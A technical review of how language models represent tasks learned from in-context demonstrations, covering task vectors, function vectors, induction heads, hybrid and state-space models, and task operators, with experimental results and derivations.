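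This bound counts real numbers, not bits, and assumes nothing about their precision. It holds because the layers can write to and read from their states only in restricted ways. Without those restrictions, a single real number could in principle hold a whole list in its digits. In tests, as the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a transformer needed to do well stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

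The advantage shifted to state-space models when the relevant input was always a fixed number of steps back. These models can retrieve that input with a convolution and keep their estimate of the weights in their state. When the delay was 16 steps, the smallest successful transformer used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest successful Mamba-2 model.

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, derived an exact minimum for a different problem. The context is a record of moves between states of an environment, with rewards, and the model estimates the value of each state, meaning the total future reward with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. A standard algorithm, temporal-difference learning, builds up the values in steps:

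$$v_\ell = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} (\gamma P)^j r$$

Here $P$ contains the observed frequencies of moves between states, and $r$ contains the average rewards. To reproduce the first $L$ steps exactly with a shared linear decoder, the compressed context needs as many tokens as there are linearly independent vectors among $r, \gamma P r, \dots, (\gamma P)^{L-1} r$. If every state gives the same reward, then $Pr = r$ and one token is enough, however long the record. In one set of tests with 2,000 moves, 24 states and 30 steps, the compressed context needed 12 tokens and took up 2.5 kibibytes, compared with 383 kibibytes for a construction that stores every move.

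When the number of tokens $m$ is below the minimum, the best achievable error shrinks roughly as $\gamma^m$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, about seven more tokens halve the error. The theorem requires the model to reproduce every intermediate step, but most users need only the final values, which are one number per state.

### Hybrid models

Many recent language models combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of softmax attention layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the ratio of the two. Models with only recurrent layers scored between about 0.1 and 0.35 on a test of recall from long prompts, compared with about 0.42 for full attention. With three recurrent layers for each attention layer, most designs came close to that score or exceeded it. The ratio hardly affected general language modelling. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that attention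 is necessary for recalling information from more than a few hundred tokens back, because recurrent layers learn such recall much more slowly.

The recurrent layers still contribute to recall. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first became available at one attention layer. When they disabled the three recurrent layers just before it, that layer's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered correctly because later attention layers compensated.

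Zeng and colleagues then took a prompt that asked about another key and copied over the output of those three recurrent layers at its final position. The model gave the other key's value in 99 per cent of cases. The recurrent layers therefore encode what to look for, and attention compares this with the stored entries. The copied vector specifies the query, and the task is the same in both prompts, so a vector that changes a model's answer is not necessarily a task representation.

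Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for task representations in transformers, state-space models and hybrids with about one billion parameters. When they consistently swapped the labels in classification tasks, every architecture could learn the new labels from the demonstrations, though attention-based models gained most from extra examples. For tasks such as naming a country's capital, they averaged the outputs of selected heads over prompts with demonstrations and added these averages to prompts without demonstrations. This improved the answers of transformers and Mamba but had hardly any effect in Mamba-2. In hybrids, the benefit came mainly from the attention layers.

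Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism. But Mamba-2 has no attention layers, so it must still carry information from distant demonstrations in its fixed-size state. The intervention changed the heads' outputs at the last token, not the state itself. An inserted vector can therefore have almost no effect even on a model that depends entirely on a fixed-size summary.

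## Replacing the demonstrations with one vector in language models

An ordinary language model has no built-in bottleneck, so researchers have to find a possible summary inside it and test whether that summary can do the work of the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues looked in the residual stream at the final arrow. They supposed that the lower layers use the demonstrations to write a description of the task there, and that the upper layers apply it to the query. For the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", their test has four steps:

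1. Replace "Corn" with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and run the model on the changed prompt.
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations, and overwrite the arrow's residual stream after layer $L$ with $\theta$.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the answer is "Yellow".

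The short second prompt contains no demonstrations, so the upper layers cannot attend to any. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query instead of using a dummy one and blocking attention to it, but this gave poor results.

They tried different values of $L$ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of queries. In LLaMA models with 32, 40 and 60 layers, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer. Presumably, the arrow's vector does not yet encode the task in the earliest layers. In the last layers, it is already starting to encode an answer to "Plum", and few layers remain to process "Corn".

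The experiment covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks with one-token answers, from changing letters to naming capitals. With the inserted vector, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. The results for LLaMA 13B show how much the tasks differ:

| Task | Neither | Inserted vector | Demonstrations |
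|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Over all 18 tasks, this model's accuracy averaged 87 per cent with demonstrations and 79 per cent with the vector. Some drops in other models were much larger. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, accuracy on English-to-Spanish translation was 76 per cent with demonstrations and 26 per cent with the vector.

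A task vector should also stay similar when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. In LLaMA 13B, the words most strongly associated with the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", which did not appear in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the equivalent list was mostly single letters and words like "in" and "and", so a vector can work without a readable meaning.

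### Whether the model normally relies on the vector

These results show that one vector is enough for most of the tasks. In an ordinary prompt, however, the heads at the arrow can also read the demonstrations in every layer. To test which the model would follow, Hendel and colleagues gave it demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another task with the same kind of input. When the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for turning them into gerunds ("go" to "going"), the model gave the gerund 95 per cent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

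The gerund result is the clearest. The LLaMA models never gave gerunds when they had neither demonstrations nor a vector, so the vector must have caused them. In another pair, the tasks were to choose the first and last items of a list. The LLaMA models chose the first item 77 to 96 per cent of the time without demonstrations, so inserting a vector could have had a similar effect just by erasing the demonstrated task.

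The conflict test is good evidence that the layers above $L$ mostly follow the vector, even when they can attend to contrary demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about the layers below. In a normal run, those layers could also compare "Corn" with the earlier inputs and write the result at the arrow. Overwriting the arrow would erase that result along with the original task description, so the output would follow the vector whether or not the model normally makes such comparisons. Testing whether the task description is necessary would require removing it while leaving everything else at the arrow intact.

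Newer models also have task vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and on Qwen3 models. In Gemma 3, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The other two tasks involved counting colours or fruits in a list. The models learned these from the prompt, but a single vector recovered less than half of the accuracy they reached with 32 demonstrations.

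Li and colleagues also found that a simple linear classifier could identify the task from the activations at almost any token in the prompt. But task vectors that made the model perform the task came mainly from the colon just before an answer, and most other formatting tokens did not give reliable ones.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and others independently found much the same effect and looked for its source in individual attention heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), they first averaged the state at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average after layer 12 of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the model gave correct antonyms for 24 per cent of prompts without demonstrations.

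Todd and colleagues then measured how much each head contributed. For task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answered correctly. They next shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that an antonym prompt might pair "hot" with "small". A shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ has the same words and layout as before, but its pairs no longer show the task. Finally, they replaced the head's output $a$ in this prompt with its average $\bar a^t$ and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

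$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

They averaged the effect over tasks and prompts and kept the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J this meant 10 of 448 heads, and in Llama 2 70B it meant 100 of 5,120. The same set $\mathcal{A}$ serves every task. A function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^t$$

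The table gives accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and capitals, when Todd and colleagues added the vector about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

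These percentages count only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure the share of those correct answers that the vector restored. The choice of heads mattered a great deal. Adding the simple average of the last token's state at the same layer of GPT-J gave only 9.5 per cent accuracy without demonstrations. On 34 further tasks, the function vector gave 46 per cent accuracy in GPT-J and 74 per cent in Llama 2 70B.

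In GPT-J, the function vector worked much better with shuffled demonstrations than with none. Shuffled pairs still show the prompt's format and the kind of answer it needs, so the vector probably does not supply all of that information.

A function vector does more than make certain answer words more likely. The capitals vector is associated with words such as "Moscow" and "Paris", so Todd and colleagues built another vector that matched its 100 most likely words. Replacing the original with a vector built this way lowered accuracy from 83 to 58 per cent for capitals and from 48 to 5 per cent for antonyms. Function vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to compute the answer from the vector and the query. This fits the form $f(x; \theta)$, in which $\theta$ specifies a function that the model already has.

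The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of the inserted word 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55 per cent of the time with it. With the English-to-French vector, it sometimes translated the rest of the sentence as well, although the demonstrations had contained only single words, so the vector had evidently captured something broader than the demonstrated task.

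Vectors for some tasks can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. To make one for naming the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. In GPT-J, the resulting vector gave the correct answer for 60 per cent of lists, compared with 32 per cent for ten demonstrations of the combined task. The model could evidently do the task but often failed to infer it from the prompt. The same method gave only 6 per cent for translating the last word into French, where demonstrations gave 45 per cent, so a vector does not always have separate parts for selecting a word and transforming it.

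### Task and format in the same vector

Todd and colleagues changed the prefixes and separators in the prompt and found that function vectors still worked, though less reliably. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested a larger change of format, from open-ended to multiple-choice questions. They built function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and cause and effect, in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. For the same relation, vectors from the two formats were nearly orthogonal.

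They inserted these vectors into English prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations. For the query "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French words more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model output an opening bracket.

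Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads that gave similar outputs for prompts sharing a relation, even when the prompts had different formats. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. But these heads were mostly different from the earlier ones, and their vectors had a smaller effect when the formats matched and almost none without demonstrations. So the heads that represented the relation most abstractly were not the ones that influenced the answer most.

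*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) separates these functions in Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images, by replacing the demonstrations with two trained vectors. On one test, the "context" vector increased the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first among the possible answers by 10 percentage points. Yet the model generated the right answer for only 0.3 per cent of prompts, because the most likely next token was usually not an answer at all. The second, "readout" vector mostly fixed this. An insertion can therefore transfer useful information about the task and still score close to zero if the experimenter counts only generated answers.

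### Induction heads

A rival account of in-context learning centres on induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and makes it more likely to come next. This requires heads in two layers. A head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position, so the position of "Curie" carries information about "Marie". The induction head uses this record to locate "Curie" and copy it.

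Copying of this kind is close to a nearest-neighbour method, but exact matching on a new word like "Corn" finds nothing useful to copy.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning. It measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text. A model can do well on this measure by using the longer context in any way, such as predicting names that appeared earlier, even if the text contains no demonstrations.

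Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. They found function-vector heads by Todd and colleagues' method, using 26 tasks, and kept 19 other tasks for the final test. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores were still correlated, and in most models the leading function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

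Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more. To separate the effects, they removed induction heads but kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the two types grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model they were about equally important.

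The difference in error between early and late tokens gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this difference depended more on induction heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier work had measured a different ability, which explains much of the disagreement.

The experiment favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for raising accuracy on prompts with demonstrations, but selected induction heads for how they attend to random text. A head that matched "Corn" with "Lime" because both are foods might help with the task and still have a low induction score. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that larger models do not rely mainly on exact copying, but weaker evidence against comparison in general.

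### How the two types of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

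One explanation is that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn a more powerful one. Accuracy with demonstrations began to improve when induction heads appeared and continued to rise as function-vector heads developed. Yin and Steinhardt also consider the possibility that some heads perform both functions, so their induction scores fall as they attend to a wider range of things. That would not explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance so much. Neither idea has been tested directly, for example by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

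The balance between function-vector heads and induction heads also depends on how a model gets its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and two variants of the same depth. One variant started with four layers and grew by copying them during training, and the other applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for tasks with demonstrations, but both variants relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four-layer network.

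Removing several heads at once shows only their net effect. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models on number rules, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7. Among the heads that responded to the demonstrations' labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In one test, removing either group alone considerably changed the model's preference for the right label, but removing both had almost no effect on average.

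Removing only the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six settings, but the models were poor at these tasks to begin with. The largest gain was from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent, on a task with two possible answers. A head's role also depends on the task, since one group of heads suppressed the right answer in number rules but supported it in an antonym task.

### Separable tasks and accuracy

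Inserted vectors work better for some tasks than for others. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, explain this by dividing the model into an encoder, which identifies the task, and a decoder, which carries it out, much like $A$ and $f$ in the factorisation. A model may be able to carry out a task but fail to distinguish it from another.

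Han and colleagues first trained a small transformer on four groups of regression tasks, each using a different four of the 16 inputs. As the hidden states for the groups separated, the model learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs. Inserting another group's average hidden state then increased the model's error. In a different mixture, which included linear and leaky-ReLU regression, the states overlapped although the model did well on most of the tasks. They suggest that the model solved these with one shared algorithm and so did not need to distinguish them.

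The experiments on pretrained models used two families of six tasks with similar-looking inputs. In one family, the model had to find the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it had to apply a logical operation, such as AND or XOR, to two five-digit binary numbers. Each family also had a null task with random answers.

To compute their measure, task decodability, they take the hidden state just before the answer in each prompt and find the ten nearest states from other prompts. The prompt counts as correct if most of these states belong to its task. Random guessing among seven tasks would give about 0.14. The score depends on which tasks are compared, since almost any model could distinguish translation from arithmetic.

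In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with higher scores generally had higher accuracy. AND and OR were easy to separate, while XOR and XNOR overlapped with the null task. The same relation between score and accuracy held in Llama-3.1-70B, three Gemma-2 models and an 8-billion-parameter Mamba model. In OLMo-7B, the two rose together during training.

A correlation could just mean that common tasks are easier both to recognise and to do, so Han and colleagues also changed the model's state directly. Inserting the average state for the correct task improved accuracy by up to about 14 per cent on well-separated tasks, and inserting the state for the null task reduced it by up to about 15 per cent. On overlapping tasks, the gain and loss were only about 2 and 6 per cent.

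They then fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the results with those from the original model and from changing only the prompt.

| Model | Word types: decodability | Word types: accuracy | Logic: decodability | Logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
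| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Different prompting | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the task, so training them improves the representation that every later layer uses. Training the last layers can't correct a task representation that earlier layers formed. It also can't change the decodability score, which they measured near the middle of the model.

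The last two rows complicate this explanation. Fine-tuning the last layers more than doubled accuracy on logic without changing decodability, so the decoder had been a serious weakness as well. Better prompting made the word-type tasks as separable as early fine-tuning did, but accuracy was only half as high. Early fine-tuning must therefore have improved something besides how well the tasks were separated. The first ten layers also process the sentences and numbers, and changes there affect all the layers above.

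### A context vector for every layer

There is no standard way to build or insert a task vector. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods vary widely in where and how they extract it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, use activations from every layer. Their method, I2CL, runs the model on each demonstration separately and saves the attention and MLP outputs at its last token. Averaging these over the demonstrations gives two vectors per layer, $\bar a_l$ and $\bar m_l$. When the model processes a query without demonstrations, I2CL mixes them into the residual stream at every position:

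$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (\lambda^a_l \bar a_l + \beta^a_l a_l) + (\lambda^m_l \bar m_l + \beta^m_l m_l)$$

Here $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs for the query itself. The four coefficients in each layer control the mixture, and a short training run adjusts them to make the demonstrations' own labels more likely. For Llama 2 7B, the stored vectors contain 262,144 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a single task vector. This size is still fixed, and it equals the size of the model's ordinary key-value cache for one token.

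On nine text-classification datasets, with topics including film reviews, news and hate speech, Llama 2 7B had these average accuracies:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 58.1% |
| Single task vector | 66.2% |
| I2CL | 75.1% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 76.4% |

I2CL's average accuracy is close to that of demonstrations largely because of one dataset. On judging whether a sentence is subjective, I2CL scored 73.8 per cent and demonstrations scored 52.6. Without that dataset, I2CL averages 75.3 per cent and demonstrations average 79.3. I2CL's largest shortfall was on classifying emotions, where it scored 63.7 per cent against 75.5 for demonstrations.

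I2CL's performance depended on both the number of layers and the number of positions it used. Restricting it to the early third of the layers gave no improvement over no demonstrations, and restricting it to the middle or late third gave about 64 per cent. Using all layers but only the last token position gave 66.8 per cent. For these classification tasks, a vector at one layer and one position therefore leaves out much that a larger summary can supply.

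In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the demonstrations random labels. Accuracy hardly changed, at 74.4 per cent, when they did this while building the vectors, but it fell to 46.9 per cent when they did it while training the coefficients. The averaged activations seem to describe the general kind of task, while the coefficients adapt the model to the correct pairing of texts and labels. There are only 128 coefficients, and they also work with new demonstrations of the same task, but learning them requires gradient descent. I2CL is therefore partly fine-tuning, and its accuracy does not measure how much a model compresses into a vector when it only reads a prompt.

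## Tasks on which one vector is not enough

In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the task is to switch the case of each letter. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-7B ten demonstrations of this task, and its accuracy was 100 per cent. When they replaced the demonstrations with a task vector, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The model usually produced the right letter, but its choice of case was close to random. Separate vectors for each direction gave 91 per cent accuracy for lowercase to uppercase and 99 per cent for the reverse.

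Dong and colleagues had predicted this failure from their theory of task vectors. They propose that an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration, which the model has blended from all the real ones. They call this the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture in the version published in 2026, and called it the Linear Combination Conjecture in an earlier version.

### One demonstration blended from many

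The theory comes from linear transformers trained on regression prompts. Each demonstration has three tokens: an input, an arrow and an output. The arrow tokens start out empty. At the weight settings that Dong and colleagues analysed, the first layer fills each arrow with a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Apart from scale factors, its contents are

$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

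Inserting this vector into a prompt that contains only a query gives the later layers a single demonstration, $(\bar x, \bar y)$. Linear attention then applies the matrix $W = \bar y\,\bar x^\top$, which has rank one.

Blending loses information that linear attention would normally keep. Suppose the task is to swap the two entries of a vector, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Linear attention on both adds up two products and gets

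$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the entries of any query. An equal blend has the input (½, ½) and the output (½, ½), so every entry of its matrix is ¼. It maps the query (1, 0) to (¼, ¼), an even mix of the right answer and the wrong one. Unequal positive weights favour the right answer for one of the two queries and the wrong answer for the other, so accuracy is still 50 per cent.

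The general proof is short. Any rank-one matrix can be written as $W = ab^\top$, so $Wx = (b^\top x)\,a$ is a multiple of $a$ for every $x$. Suppose that $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, and that neither vector is zero. Both are then multiples of $a$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. It follows that

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

so $c^2 = 1$, and either $y = x$ or $y = -x$. A rank-one matrix therefore cannot swap two vectors unless they are equal or opposite.

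Dong and colleagues tested this on "bijection tasks", which mix a mapping with its inverse in the same prompt. The table gives some of their results for Llama-7B.

| Task | One way: demonstrations | One way: vector | Both ways: demonstrations | Both ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters to capitals | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
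| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

Changing the case of letters is the clearest example, because the model does it perfectly when given demonstrations. With demonstrations of translation between English and French, it translates about 83 per cent of words correctly in either direction, but only 54 per cent when the prompt mixes the two directions. Some of the vector's poor result on mixed translation therefore reflects a difficulty the model has even with demonstrations.

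### From linear models to language models

Task vectors fail on fewer tasks than the rank-one argument implies. A rank-one matrix sends every query to a multiple of the same output, so it could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" unless the two capitals had parallel vectors. Yet the task vector did this with 91 per cent accuracy. It also scored 98 per cent on copying letters and 73 per cent on antonyms. Dong and colleagues attribute these two results to the exceptions in their proof, $y = x$ and $y = -x$, but the proof concerns a single pair. To copy 26 letters with linearly independent vectors, a matrix needs a rank of at least 26. The successes must therefore depend on something that language models have and the linear model lacks.

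One candidate is the residual stream, which carries the query forward. Suppose each capital letter's vector equals the small letter's vector plus the same vector $d$, and $g$ is a direction for which $g^\top x$ is 0 for small letters and 1 for capitals. The rule

$$y = x + d - 2(g^\top x)\,d$$

then changes the case of all 26 letters, although the part that it adds to the query is only a constant and a rank-one term. This is impossible in the linear model because inputs and outputs occupy separate parts of the vector, so the query cannot serve as a first draft of the answer. In a language model, a limit on rank does not by itself explain the failure.

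There is better evidence that the vector is a blend. Dong and colleagues measured how much each attention link contributed to the answer. Inserting the vector worked best at layer 13, and just before that, at layer 12, the final arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. They also changed one demonstration at a time and found that later ones influenced the vector more. Their theory predicts the same pattern if tokens can attend only to earlier ones and some tokens are dropped at random during training.

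It is less clear that the later layers treat the blend as a demonstration. In small linear transformers, an inserted vector performed about as well as one ordinary demonstration, but in Llama-13B it often did much better. On grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, accuracy was 85 per cent with the vector and 56 per cent with one demonstration, while on factual tasks the two were about equal. A blend of ten demonstrations might be better than a typical single one, but the result fits equally well with the vector being a code that selects a function the model already has.

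*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that an inserted vector's effect passes through the later layers in a largely linear way, even though those layers have non-linear parts. Vectors inserted early rotate towards task-relevant directions, while those inserted late mostly change in length. This makes it more reasonable to model the vector's effect as linear, but it does not make the map from query to answer linear, because the query follows its own path through the same layers.

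If one blended demonstration is too few, several should help. Dong and colleagues tested this using prompts with four real demonstrations. On bijection tasks, Llama-13B scored 67.2 per cent with no vector, 70.4 per cent with a vector at the last arrow, and 72.5 per cent with a different vector at every arrow. The two-point gain from using several vectors fits the prediction, but it is small given that having only one was supposed to be the main obstacle. Even without the vectors, four demonstrations would allow a linear model a matrix of rank four.

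Another possible explanation is that the model learned from ordinary text to capitalise words and to give antonyms, but the text contained very few examples of reversing the case of each letter. A vector could select either of the learned functions but not case reversal. With the demonstrations available, the model could match a lowercase letter with earlier lowercase letters and apply the same change. An antonym task needs no such matching because the same function works in both directions.

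### Task operators

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. A head's output $u$ is an average of value vectors $v_i$ with weights $\exp(s_i)/Z$, where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentials. Let $C$ be the set of demonstration tokens, and let $Z'$ be the same sum over the other tokens only. The average splits into two parts:

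$$u = \frac{Z'}{Z}\sum_{i \notin C} \frac{\exp(s_i)}{Z'}\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in C} \frac{\exp(s_i)}{Z}\,v_i = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it gave the demonstrations no attention, $w = Z'/Z$ is the share of attention left for the other tokens, and $b$ is the contribution of the demonstrations. For example, suppose a head gives three quarters of its attention to the demonstrations, whose values average 8, while the other values average 4. Then $w$ = 0.25, $u'$ = 4 and $b$ = 6, and the output is 1 + 6 = 7.

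The identity only splits a sum in two, so it would also hold if random text replaced the demonstrations. Both $w$ and $b$ also depend on the query, because its query vector sets the attention scores. The identity is therefore not evidence of a compact summary. The evidence comes from averaging $w$ and $b$ over some queries and testing the averages on others.

Xiong and colleagues ran each model on eight demonstrations followed by each of 32 queries and recorded $w$ and $b$ for every head in every layer. They averaged these values separately for each fixed token of the prompt's template, such as the colon after "Output". All the query's content tokens shared one average, and all the generated tokens shared another. These averages form the task operator. To apply it, they ran the model without demonstrations and replaced each head's output $u'$ with $wu' + b$.

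The operator has a fixed size and does not depend on the new query, so it meets both requirements for $A(S)$. But it is much larger than a task vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the operator needs 132,096 numbers for each kind of position (32 scaling factors and 4,096 shift values in each of 32 layers), compared with 4,096 for a task vector.

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B. The first two tasks use random sequences of five to twelve letters. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

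| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Remove repeated letters | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| English to French | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| GSM8K | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| MATH-500 | 19% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 61% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21% | 23% | 20% | 33% | 35% |

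On reversal, the operator recovers most of what the demonstrations provide, while the two vectors recover little. The margin was smaller when Xiong and colleagues repeated the test on repeated letters with ten random sets of demonstrations, where the operator averaged 64 per cent and the function vector 56.

They also show that $w$ and $b$ are stable. Across four models and three tasks, $w$ varied by less than 10 per cent of its average at 81 per cent of the places they measured, and the directions of $b$ were very similar at 92 per cent. The operator's success on new queries is stronger evidence than this stability, because a head that always attends to punctuation would give stable values on any task. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the operator's accuracy rose from 20 to 29 per cent when the number of queries rose from 8 to 24, but the stability figures hardly changed. Accuracy seems to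 depend on a few places that these figures do not reflect.

### Reasoning tasks

The operator was less useful on some reasoning tasks in Llama models. It worked well on GSM8K, where it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 38 to 76 per cent, while demonstrations raised it to 80 per cent. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, demonstrations improved the two Llama models by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the operator's effect ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.5. That loss amounts to seven of the 198 GPQA questions, so it may be due to chance.

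Xiong and colleagues see this as a sign that the operator reproduces the effect of the demonstrations and does not just improve the model in general. That is reasonable given the gains elsewhere, but the Llama results on these two tests are weak evidence by themselves, because an operator with no useful information would also fail to improve accuracy.

Some of the gains on reasoning tasks probably come from the form of the answer. The scoring program searched for the words "The answer is" and stopped the model after 512 tokens, so a model could improve by finishing sooner and using those words. Xiong and colleagues also tested an operator made for GSM8K on MATH-500, which uses the same closing sentence. In Qwen3-4B it scored 51.2 per cent, the same as the operator made for MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is a letter in brackets, the GSM8K operator scored 21.7 per cent, while the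 operator made for GPQA-Diamond scored 33.3 per cent. The operator may therefore encode how to set out a solution more than how to solve the problem.

### Where the operator acts

Much of the operator's advantage comes from acting at more positions. In Qwen3-4B, the part for the template tokens alone matched the full operator's 67 per cent on translation, but scored 8 per cent on reversal. Adding the part for the query's letters raised the reversal score to 18 per cent, and adding the part for the generated tokens as well raised it to 39 per cent. A task vector acts only once, just before the answer, so it doesn't act on the query's letters or the generated tokens.

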